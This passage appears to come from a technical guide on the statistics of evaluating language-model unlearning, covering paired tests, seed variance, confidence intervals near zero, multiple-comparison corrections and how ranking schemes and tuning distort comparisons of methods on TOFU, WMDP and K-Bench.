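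χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 60 = 6.0

This gives a p-value of 0.014. The standard error of the difference is also smaller, at 1.9 points:

paired standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

When the models disagree on only a few questions, the evaluator should compute the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which eight of 20 problems favour one method and one favours the other. The chance that nine fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 is 20/512, or 0.039.

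Pairing helps less when both models are close to chance. If two models guess independently on four-choice questions, exactly one of them will be right on 37.5% of the questions, and the paired standard error will be no smaller than the ordinary one. Pairing helps on questions that both models still answer from knowledge, or that both get wrong for the same reason.

### The minimum detectable difference

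The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, with a significance threshold of 0.05. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors isn't enough, because the measured difference would fall below the threshold about half the time. The evaluator needs another 0.84 standard errors:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

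where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. For the three parts of WMDP, the formula gives these values in percentage points:

| Questions | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 37.5% (both guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (408) | 4.4 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Biology (1,273) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Cybersecurity (1,987) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Phi-1.5 starts only 8.4 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions. If one method removes more knowledge than another by 30% of that range, their scores differ by 2.5 points, and a single comparison of two models near chance would probably not detect the difference. The evaluator can work this out before unlearning anything by guessing d from earlier results.

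Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. All of these figures account only for the noise from the choice of questions.

### Sampled answers

If a model samples K answers to each of n questions, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

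Increasing K reduces only the second term. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling noise is typically larger than question noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers is often worth the compute. Wang also warns that the spread between repeated runs on the same questions contains no question noise, although many papers report it as the only error.

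A multiple-choice test scored from option probabilities has no noise from sampling the model's answers. Lowering the temperature is a worse way to remove this noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature would also hide occasional leaks in an unlearning test.

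### Hardware and software

Even greedy decoding can give different answers on different machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers slightly changes the result. That order depends on the GPU and on how many prompts it processes at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

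*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the accuracy of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters varied across 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.94 points in the common 16-bit format BF16 and 0.13 points in 32-bit precision. On a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a model that writes out long chains of reasoning varied by 9.15 points in BF16 and not at all in 32-bit precision.

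TOFU answers are only a sentence or two, so rounding has fewer chances to change them, but a near-tie between two tokens can still change exact memorization or extraction strength. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format and showed that the number format matters even on one machine. Using 32-bit precision is an easy remedy for small models, since the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model then take up only 4 gigabytes.

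Rounding affects training too, so two runs with the same seed can produce different models. An evaluator can check for this by training twice with the same seed and comparing the scores.

### Starting models and unlearning runs

Unlearning the same starting model ten times shows how much the results vary between unlearning runs, but all ten results share any peculiarities of that starting model. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects the average result.

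Let Z be the score after one training run and one unlearning run. Its variance has two parts:

variance of Z = σ²_train + σ²_unlearn

σ²_train is the variance, across starting models, of each model's average score over all possible unlearning runs. σ²_unlearn is the variance in score between unlearning runs from the same starting model, averaged over starting models.

Now suppose the evaluator trains I starting models and unlearns each one J times. For one starting model, averaging the J runs reduces the unlearning part to σ²_unlearn / J. The training part stays the same because the J runs have the same starting model. Averaging over I independent starting models then divides everything by I:

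variance of the mean = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

With a single starting model, the variance can never fall below σ²_train, however many times the evaluator repeats the unlearning.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated both parts for image classifiers, training 75 starting models and running each unlearning method ten times on each. The methods had to make a classifier forget one class of pictures. For UNSIR, which damages the unwanted class with specially constructed noise and then repairs the rest of the model, the accuracy on the forgotten class had a training variance of 38.6 and an unlearning variance of 22.9, in squared percentage points. The formula then gives:

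| Starting models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 2 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 points |

The mean score over ten unlearning runs has a standard deviation of 6.4 points if all the runs start from one model, and 2.5 if each starts from a separately trained model. An evaluator who used only one starting model would not notice the larger error. The ten scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, so the evaluator would estimate a standard error of 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points, which is less than a quarter of the true value.

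These figures are averages over ten combinations of dataset and forgotten class, and the training variance varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 48. The relative size of the training and unlearning variances also depends on the method. When the task was to forget a narrower class, Random Labels had a training variance of 7.2 and an unlearning variance of 43.4, so repeating the unlearning was more informative than repeating the training. The corrected version of SSD, a method that shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, has no randomness of its own, so repeating it on one model gives the same score every time. Across starting models, however, its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points.

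### Evidence from language models

The language-model experiment in Lanyon and colleagues' appendix is much smaller. They trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with different seeds, then ran each of several methods from the OpenUnlearning library once on every copy, using the 1% forget set. The two baselines, further fine-tuning and retraining, had four seeds each. They plot the results as points but give no table of variances. They describe wide distributions of model utility and forget quality for some methods, including gradient ascent, with results from different seeds covering nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

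This shows that a single run can be unrepresentative, but not that the starting model is the cause. Each starting model was unlearned only once, so the variance between starting models can't be separated from the variance between unlearning runs. Forget quality is also a poor score for this purpose, because its p-value varies widely by chance even between retain-only models. A more useful test would use three unlearning runs per starting model, with loss or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance D as the score.

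Other studies of language models vary the unlearning run or do not separate the two sources:

- *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats unlearning of Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The intervals for the forget-set likelihood are narrow for the first few steps and then widen steadily, so the spread measured after light unlearning may be too small for a longer run.
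- Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested a method called SalUn on an 8-billion-parameter model. With one seed, its forget accuracy after 4-bit quantization was 0.051, just above their limit of 0.05. Over three seeds the average was 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.049.
- *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports three unlearning seeds on two diffusion language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The forget-set ROUGE-L was 0.027 ± 0.005 on one and 0.000 ± 0.000 on the other.

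The last paper attributes its small spreads to the method rather than to any single training draw. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because only the unlearning and evaluation seeds changed. A standard deviation of zero on a score of zero also shows little about stability, since the score had no room to vary.

### How many runs of each kind

To separate the two variances, an evaluator needs at least two starting models and at least two unlearning runs on each. Here is a made-up case with three of each, where the score is forget-set accuracy in percent:

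| Starting model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 34 | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| Second | 41 | 39 | 43 | 41 | 4 |
| Third | 36 | 35 | 40 | 37 | 7 |

The unlearning variance is 5, the average of the last column. The variance of the three means is 20.3, but this includes a third of the unlearning variance, so the training variance is 20.3 − 5/3, or 18.7. If this subtraction gives a negative number, the evaluator can use zero. The overall mean has a standard error of √(20.3/3), or 2.6 points. Treating the nine scores as independent would give 1.5 points.

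Lanyon and colleagues also derive how best to divide a fixed amount of compute. The best number of unlearning runs per starting model is approximately

J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning and scoring) )

and the remaining budget determines the number of starting models. They report that training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU took roughly ten minutes. Suppose that unlearning and scoring take another five and that the two variances are equal. Then J is 1.4. In four hours, the evaluator could run 16 starting models with one unlearning run each or 12 with two, and the mean would be equally precise. One starting model with 46 unlearning runs would also take four hours, but the standard deviation of the mean would be almost three times as large.

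Using two runs per model is therefore sensible when training is this quick, since it loses no precision and allows both variances to be estimated. High precision can still be impractical. For UNSIR, Lanyon and colleagues calculate that an interval of plus or minus 1 point would require 184 starting models on average, with three unlearning runs each.

With so few runs, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the standard deviation is only a rough estimate. Student's t distribution gives the correct multiplier, which is 4.30 for three starting models, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Khan and Sohel's three SalUn scores would have a 95% interval of 0.100 plus or minus 0.12, so even their average is weak evidence of whether the method usually meets the limit of 0.05.

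Adding runs does not reduce question noise, because every run is scored on the same questions. The evaluator should report the standard error over questions separately from the spread over runs.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

The Khan and Sohel interval extends below zero, which is impossible for an accuracy. Intervals calculated over questions can do the same. If a model gives the forgotten answer to two of 40 questions, the normal formula yields an interval from −1.8% to 11.8%. If it gives the forgotten answer to none of them, the formula yields a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain.

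*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Simple bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, since resampling 40 wrong answers can only produce wrong answers.

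The Wilson interval avoids this. The normal method computes the standard error from the observed score, which is misleading when that score is 0%. Wilson's method considers every possible true rate, computes the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the rates for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. With p as the observed share, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96, the result is

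( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 0 of 400 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one, which takes quantiles of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). Standard statistics software provides both. They are hardly necessary for WMDP accuracy near 25% on more than a thousand questions, but they matter for free-text answers, where scores often fall close to zero after unlearning.

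The Wilson interval applies to a count of right answers from one model. For an average over several runs, Lanyon and colleagues suggest a transformation such as the arcsine. The evaluator replaces each run's score p with arcsin(√p), computes the mean and interval on that scale, and converts the interval's endpoints back by squaring their sines. The transformation keeps the spread of scores roughly constant, whereas the spread of raw scores shrinks as they approach zero.

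Suppose five starting models end at 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 11% after unlearning. The ordinary interval, with the multiplier for five runs, is −1.0% to 9.0%, and the arcsine interval is 0.5% to 8.7%. The centre of the arcsine interval converts back to 3.4% rather than the plain average of 4%, so the report should state which average it gives.

### When there is only one starting model

Sometimes the starting model is fixed. Meta trained and released one Llama-3.2-1B, so an evaluator who removes WMDP knowledge from it can't find out how the result would change if Meta had used another seed. The evaluator's claim is then about that model only. Several unlearning runs and a standard error over questions are enough to support it, and the error bar excludes σ²_train. The same applies to a company that must delete something from its own deployed model.

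Training seeds matter when the claim is about a method. Testing the method on several public models gives some idea of how well it generalises, though these models differ in much more than their seeds. For TOFU, the evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning, but every copy still starts from the same pretrained weights. Varying both the initial weights and the order of all the training data requires training from scratch. Roland and colleagues did this with three seeds in their experiments on children's stories.

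Many TOFU experiments don't even repeat the fine-tuning, because OpenUnlearning supplies a model that is already fine-tuned and ready for unlearning. Papers that use this model share one training seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent results.

A paper with only one training run should say so, and *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) does this well. The paper compares its method, which also weakens training examples related to the forget set, with a version that edits only the forget set. Both were tested on GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) with 736 newly written questions about 184 facts from TOFU. The simpler version leaked 75.7% of answers and the full method leaked 62.1%. A bootstrap that resampled whole facts gave a 95% interval of 9.0 to 18.3 points for the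 difference.

They also report a McNemar p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is too small to come from 184 pairs with this difference, so the test must have treated all 736 questions as independent, even though there are four questions about each fact. The bootstrap interval is therefore more reliable.

The paper states that the unlearning runs use one training seed. It adds that resampling the evaluation questions does not measure variation across seeds, and that this variation cannot be reconstructed for all the baselines from the stored results. The interval is therefore evidence that these two edited models differ on questions of this kind. The experiment does not show whether the method would win again from a newly trained GPT-2 Medium.

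## Ranking methods when the differences are small

When two unlearning methods are almost equally good, noise alone can put the worse one first. The ranking also depends on how the evaluator combines several scores into one and how much tuning each method received.

### How often the worse method comes first

Suppose that method A is truly 2 points better than method B, and that each method's score has a standard deviation of 3 points from one complete run to the next. With n runs of each method,

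standard error of the gap = 3 × √(2/n)

The order is wrong whenever the measured gap falls below zero. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, this happens as often as the table shows:

| Runs per method | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 32% |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 15% |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 2% |

Getting the order right takes fewer runs than showing that the difference is real. With 20 runs, A comes out ahead 98% of the time, but the gap is significant at the 0.05 level only about 56% of the time. For the conventional 80%, the evaluator needs

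runs per method ≈ 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

which comes to about 36. A true gap of 1 point would take about 141.

Thirty-six runs are feasible on a small model. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run on TOFU's 10% forget set with Llama-3.2-1B takes about 10 minutes with gradient difference and 20 with NPO, so 36 runs would take about 6 hours with gradient difference and 12 with NPO, plus the time to train the starting models.

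The evaluator will need fewer runs if both methods are applied to the same starting models and the results are compared pair by pair. If half of the variance comes from the starting model and shifts both methods equally, that half cancels when the paired results are subtracted, and about 18 starting models are enough.

### Twenty-eight pairs

Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and each gets a single run, again with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 8.5 points on average, which looks like a substantial difference.

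Significance tests don't solve this on their own. An evaluator who tests all 28 pairs at the 0.05 level will find at least one "significant" difference about half the time, although none exists. The evaluator therefore has to make the threshold stricter, and there are several ways to do it:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a pair must reach 0.05/28, or 0.0018. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%.
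- Holm's method gives the same guarantee and loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false differences among those reported. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/28, and accepts the first k.

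Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.012, and all the others are above 0.05. Without correction, five pairs differ significantly. Four remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and two after Holm's.

Stricter thresholds require more runs. At the Bonferroni threshold, having an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gap requires about 71 runs per method. Researchers who propose one new method can avoid many of the extra runs by deciding beforehand to test only that method against the other seven, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

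### How a combined score sets the order

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They describe their procedure as the one from SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public competition on removing sensitive content from language models. The procedure groups the metrics into memorization, privacy and utility and combines the three results into one score. Dorna and colleagues chose the metrics within each group partly based on their own faithfulness and robustness tests, so a comparison with the competition itself needs the formula from its task description.

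The memorization score is the harmonic mean of four values, each equal to 1 minus one of these knowledge metrics: extraction strength, exact memorization, paraphrased probability and the truth ratio. A higher score means less knowledge, so it is labeled "forgetting" in the table below. The privacy score is the harmonic mean of four numbers that measure how closely the model's membership-inference results match those of a retain-only model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the answers to forget-set questions, scaled so that the untouched model scores 1.

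UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the tokens to be forgotten. AltPO trains it to prefer plausible alternative answers, and IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to say "I don't know".

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean of all three | Harmonic mean without privacy | Plain average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
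| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The first two combined scores come from the paper, and the plain average follows from the three parts.

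For NPO, the harmonic mean of the three parts is

3 / (1/0.52 + 1/0.06 + 1/0.99) = 3 / (1.92 + 16.67 + 1.01) = 0.15

Privacy contributes 16.67 of the 19.60 in the denominator of NPO's combined score. If NPO's privacy score were 0.07 instead of 0.06, its combined score would be 0.17, a bigger change than the gap between the four methods at 0.14 and 0.15. If its forgetting score rose from 0.52 to a perfect 1.00, its combined score would reach only 0.16.

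In general, a small change in one part x changes a harmonic mean H of k parts by about

change in H ≈ (H/x)² / k × change in x

Noise in NPO's privacy score is therefore more than doubled in the combined score, while noise in its forgetting score has almost no effect. Rounding also matters, because a privacy score printed as 0.06 could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, which puts NPO's combined score between 0.14 and 0.16. A reader can't work out the order of these four methods from the printed component scores.

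The four methods also have different faults. IdkNLL scores 0.08 on forgetting, compared with 0.31 for the retain-only model, so it has removed too little. The other three score well above 0.31, so they have removed too much. The combined score does not show this difference, which matters to someone choosing a method.

SimNPO's lead over RMU at the top of the table is just as fragile. If SimNPO's privacy score fell from 0.63 to 0.60, RMU would be first. Dorna and colleagues don't report error bars for the ranking or the number of seeds. If the true gap were 0.01 and the run-to-run standard deviation were 0.03, a single run of each method would give the wrong order 41% of the time.

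In an appendix, Dorna and colleagues repeat the ranking without the privacy score. Gradient difference moves from last place to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The two rankings have a rank correlation of about −0.6, so methods that rank high in one tend to rank low in the other. They note that different ranking schemes produce very different results, and leave the choice of an ideal scheme to later work.

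The appendix gives the retain-only model, which never saw the forget set, a score of 0.58, the same as in the main table. But the two components of that score are 0.31 and 0.99, and their harmonic mean is 0.47. With that correction, six of the eight methods score higher than the retain-only model, so this ranking rewards over-unlearning. The three-part ranking is more sensible, but only because the privacy score partly offsets the forgetting score, which also rewards over-unlearning.

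The plain average gives yet another order. SimNPO stays first, but gradient difference comes second because its forgetting score of 0.97 offsets its near-zero privacy score in the average.

Evaluation choices can reverse rankings in other fields too. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept two systems' predictions fixed and changed only the reference answers. The systems extracted relations between things named in a document, and each system's score was the difference between its performance within sentences and across sentences. The first system scored 0.031 higher with the original reference answers and 0.005 lower with corrected ones, though the second difference is too small to distinguish from a tie. Of the thirteen reversals in their records, ten came from the choice of decision threshold and none from the scoring function, so the choice that most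 affects rankings may differ between tasks.

Lu and colleagues propose declaring a tie when reasonable ways of scoring disagree. Applying this rule to the two published rankings of unlearning methods leaves only six of the 28 pairs in a definite order. SimNPO and RMU both beat UNDIAL and IdkNLL, UNDIAL beats IdkNLL, and AltPO beats IdkDPO. AltPO's lead over IdkDPO is 0.01 in the main ranking.

### Tuning and the best of many runs

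A method with carefully tuned settings, such as the learning rate, has an advantage over one run with its defaults. Dorna and colleagues say they allowed each method 27 trials, but the settings they list give 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for gradient difference and IdkNLL.

Choosing the best of many trials inflates the result, because the winner is partly the luckiest run. Suppose that the settings make no real difference and each trial has the usual standard deviation of 3 points:

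| Trials | Average excess of the best trial over the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 27 | 6.0 points |

The difference between 20 and 27 trials hardly matters, but a new method with 27 trials would outscore an equally good older method with one trial by 6 points on average. When settings do make a difference, luck has less effect on the ranking and the bias is smaller.

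The remedy is to choose the setting first, rerun it with new seeds, and report only the new runs. Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate in unlearning because the developer knows exactly what the model should forget. This is right for a developer who will deploy the winning model, since the score is accurate for that model on those questions, but it doesn't justify using the score to estimate how well the method will do next time.

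A second problem arises when the evaluator chooses each method's settings using only some of the scores that will later be used to judge it. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, then judged the selected models on privacy as well.

SimNPO's first place may partly reflect how each method's settings were selected, which was based on forgetting and utility scores. The selected SimNPO model has a forgetting score of 0.32 and full utility, so no other SimNPO setting forgot much more without losing utility. For NPO, the selection rule picked a setting with a forgetting score of 0.52 and a utility of 0.99, and the final ranking then penalised it for overshooting. A gentler NPO setting might have ranked as well as SimNPO, but the selection rule would not have picked it.

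The ranking without privacy uses the same selection rule, so it compares the methods on the score they were tuned for. It shows which method can push forgetting furthest without losing utility. None of the methods were tuned for the score used in the three-part ranking.

Tuned settings are also hard to reuse. Yang and colleagues needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find a good setting, and up to six more after changing the model or dataset. On Llama-3.2-1B, the training loss changed steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, so the loss does little to help decide when to stop.

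They also averaged the weights of different runs and often found a mixture of two runs that was better than either one. The best of 27 settings may therefore understate what a method can do, and a close ranking may partly reflect which method's grid happened to include a good setting. Mixtures are quick to test. A full evaluation of the 1-billion-parameter model took under 3 minutes and extraction strength alone took about 3 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for another run. But each mixture tested gives the evaluator another model to choose from, so the final model still needs to be scored on questions that weren't used to choose it.

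### A protocol with its tests fixed in advance

*K-Bench* has a more careful statistical design, although its models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and tried to remove 1,000 of them from the models with unlearning methods. Each model works as an agent that can search and look up records. A query counts as a leak if the private detail appears anywhere in the agent's visible output, including its reasoning and the results of its tool calls.

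The protocol for the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B goes as follows:

1. Fix every test before running the evaluation.
2. Ask 200 queries with each of three seeds, and pool them into 600.
3. Compare each method with the untouched model query by query, using an exact McNemar test.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately to the tests on the forget set and those on the retain set.
5. Calculate the power. With 600 queries, the test detects a 30% relative drop in leaks more than 95% of the time, if a query's results before and after unlearning have a correlation of 0.7.
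6. Require a large enough effect as well as a significant one. A method counts as forgetting only if it at least halves the leak rate.

*K-Bench* also excludes conditions in which the untouched model leaks on fewer than 10% of queries, since these leave too little to remove.

One of the interventions is a control that disturbs the model's activations in a random direction. When the details were in a searchable text collection, the control lowered the leak rate from 60.2% to 56.8%, with a corrected p-value of 0.02. This drop may be a small real effect of the disturbance or a false alarm. Neither would be unlearning, and the size requirement kept the control from counting as a success.

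Pooling the seeds is the weak point, because McNemar's test treats the 600 queries as independent, but the 200 queries with each seed share whatever went right or wrong in that run. Results can vary widely between seeds. For example, when the details were in the prompt, MLP-probe, which edits the model's activations, had an average leak score of 0.433, with a standard deviation of 0.450 across the three seeds. With some seeds the agent broke down and leaked nothing, and with others it leaked as much as before.

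If the 600 queries were independent, the standard error of the average leak rate would be at most 0.02. The standard error calculated from the three seeds is 0.450/√3, or 0.26. The 600 queries therefore provide about as much information as four independent ones, and a 95% interval based on the seeds covers every possible leak rate from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can check whether pooling is safe by comparing the observed spread across seeds with the spread expected from the choice of queries alone. For a leak rate of 0.433 on 200 queries, the expected spread is √(0.433 × 0.567 / 200), or about 0.035. Pooling does little harm if the observed spread is similar. If it is much larger, as here, the evaluator should compute one difference per seed and analyze those differences. Three seeds are then enough only for large, consistent effects. *K-Bench* includes some, such as a method that lowered the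 leak rate from 68.2% to 0.3% with similar results for every seed.

For details stored in the weights, the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B all start from the same model, which had already learned about the invented people. Even a correct analysis of the three seeds would therefore not measure the variation between starting models.

The power calculation also applies only to comparisons with the untouched model, and none of the planned tests compares one method with another. For a model that leaks on 68% of queries, a 30% relative drop is about 20 percentage points. If two methods disagree on 10% of the 600 queries, the smallest detectable difference between them is 3.6 percentage points.

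*K-Bench* nevertheless publishes a leaderboard of 20 methods, based on one seed with 200 forget queries and 200 retain queries. Its score multiplies three factors:

K-Score = (1 − leak score) × (1 − change on the retain set) × (1 − added failures of the agent)

On Mistral-7B, RMU ranks first with 0.726 and WGA second with 0.722. With 200 queries, a leak rate around 25% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 0.4-point gap is too small to show which method is better.

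The leaderboard also gives a method no score if the agent fails to complete its task properly on at least half of the queries in either set. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unmodified model already fails on 50.5%, though it is exempt from the rule. LLMU raises that figure by only 2.5 points and gets no score, just like methods that fail on every query. Sixteen of the 20 methods have no score on this model.

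A different method leads on each of the three models: FLAT on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU on Mistral-7B and LoKU on Qwen3.5-9B. Each method has only one seed, so some of these changes in rank may be noise, but many of the differences are too large for that. FLAT scores 0.763 on Llama-3.1-8B but makes the agent fail on every query on Mistral-7B. SimNPO, which led Dorna and colleagues' ranking, gets no score on any of the three models. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the tasks differ a great deal, but it does show that a ranking on one model and one task does little to predict the ranking on another.

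Coding errors can also affect a ranking. *K-Bench* compared the OpenUnlearning library's version of UNDIAL with the published formula, found differences far larger than rounding could explain, and fixed the code before testing it. If the 2025 comparison used the unrepaired code, its third-place ranking for UNDIAL applies to a somewhat different method from the published one.

### Reporting a comparison

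An evaluator can report groups of methods instead of ranking them from first to eighth. Two methods belong in the same group if the difference between them isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs. Groups can overlap, because A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, while A scores significantly better than C. The report should also give an interval for each difference. An interval from −1 to 1 point means the two methods are close to equal, while an interval from −8 to 9 points means only that there were too few runs to tell.

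Declaring ties can hide real differences. When Lu and colleagues tested their rule on machine translation systems, it caught all 14 reversals caused by the choice of scoring, but 66% of the ties it declared for German to English were false, as were 88% for Chinese to English. Single scoring methods did about as badly. A tie rule can only guard against the scoring choices it includes, and on the relation-extraction systems the rule caught only 3 of the 13 reversals.

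Comparing methods at the same utility avoids having to decide how much utility is worth. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025) proposes restoring each unlearned model's original performance on the data it should keep, and then comparing only how much it has forgotten. According to Dorna and colleagues, it does this by merging models. In the simplest version, the evaluator mixes the unlearned weights with the original ones:

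mixed weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

and lowers α from 1 until utility returns to the chosen level. A method that achieved its forgetting by damaging the whole model will need a low α and lose most of its apparent success.

Dorna and colleagues object that the original proposal relies on extraction strength alone, both for forgetting and for utility, and so misses over-unlearning and damage to fluency. An evaluator can keep the matching and use better scores. It is also worth repeating the comparison at several levels of utility, because the curves may cross. In this made-up case, both methods keep the same share of the original utility in each row, and the entries are the share of the gap to the retain-only model that each has closed:

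| Utility kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 55% |
| 85% | 85% | 70% |

Someone who can give up only 1% of utility should choose B, and someone who can give up 15% should choose A, so naming a single winner would mislead one of them. Each entry also needs an error bar that includes noise in utility, because where a curve is steep, a small error in matching utility produces a large error in measured forgetting.

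An evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate the probability that each method is best, by repeatedly resampling both the starting models and the questions and recording which method ranks first each time. The share of resamples in which a method ranks first is roughly its probability of being best. This works poorly with only three or four starting models, because resampling so few models produces too little variation.

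Suppose three methods average 60, 58 and 57 points over five independent runs each, with a known standard deviation of 3 points between runs and no earlier reason to favour any of them. Their probabilities of being best are about 82%, 14% and 4%. The leader is a reasonable choice for someone who must pick one now, even though none of the differences is statistically significant. A report should give the size of the gap along with these probabilities, because with enough runs a method can be almost certain to be best by only a tenth of a point. The probabilities also apply only to the chosen score, so an evaluator who is unsure whether to include privacy should calculate them with and without it.

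## What a reproduction on a weak benchmark can claim

A researcher who repeats a published unlearning experiment often has to use a smaller model or a different benchmark. If the result then "replicates", that can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

1. The same code gives the same numbers. This needs the original code, data and starting model, and an estimate of how much the numbers vary between runs.
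2. The effect has the same direction in a new setting. This needs a change larger than the noise, on a benchmark where the score had room to change.
3. The size of the effect agrees. This needs an interval for the difference between the two effects, on a scale that allows for different starting scores.
4. The knowledge is gone from the weights. This needs a relearning test beside a retain-only model, whatever the original paper measured.

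A benchmark is weak if the model starts close to chance on it, or if a model can pass it while still having the knowledge. A reproduction on such a benchmark can fully support the claim that its scores match the original ones, because a script that scores a model at 28% should give the same score when rerun, but the match is no evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### A 30-point fall and a model with 3 points to lose

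Li and colleagues' RMU method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. Suppose another researcher tries the method on a smaller model that starts at 28% on the same 1,273 questions.

The small model can lose at most 3 points before it reaches chance, and even that figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the starting score runs from about 25.5% to 30.5%. The minimum detectable difference is larger than 3 points whether the researcher uses an unpaired or a paired test. It is about 4.9 points for an unpaired test, which treats the two scores as independent. It is 3.5 points for a paired test, which compares them question by question, if a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong. Even if the method removed everything the small model knew, the unpaired test would detect the drop only about 40% of the time, and the paired test about 67%.

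If the score falls to 26.5%, the paired 95% interval for the drop is −1.0 to 4.0 points. That interval includes both zero and the full usable range of 3 points, so the method may have removed nothing or everything. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's usable range. The same share here would be a drop of 2.5 points, which is also inside the interval, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the original.

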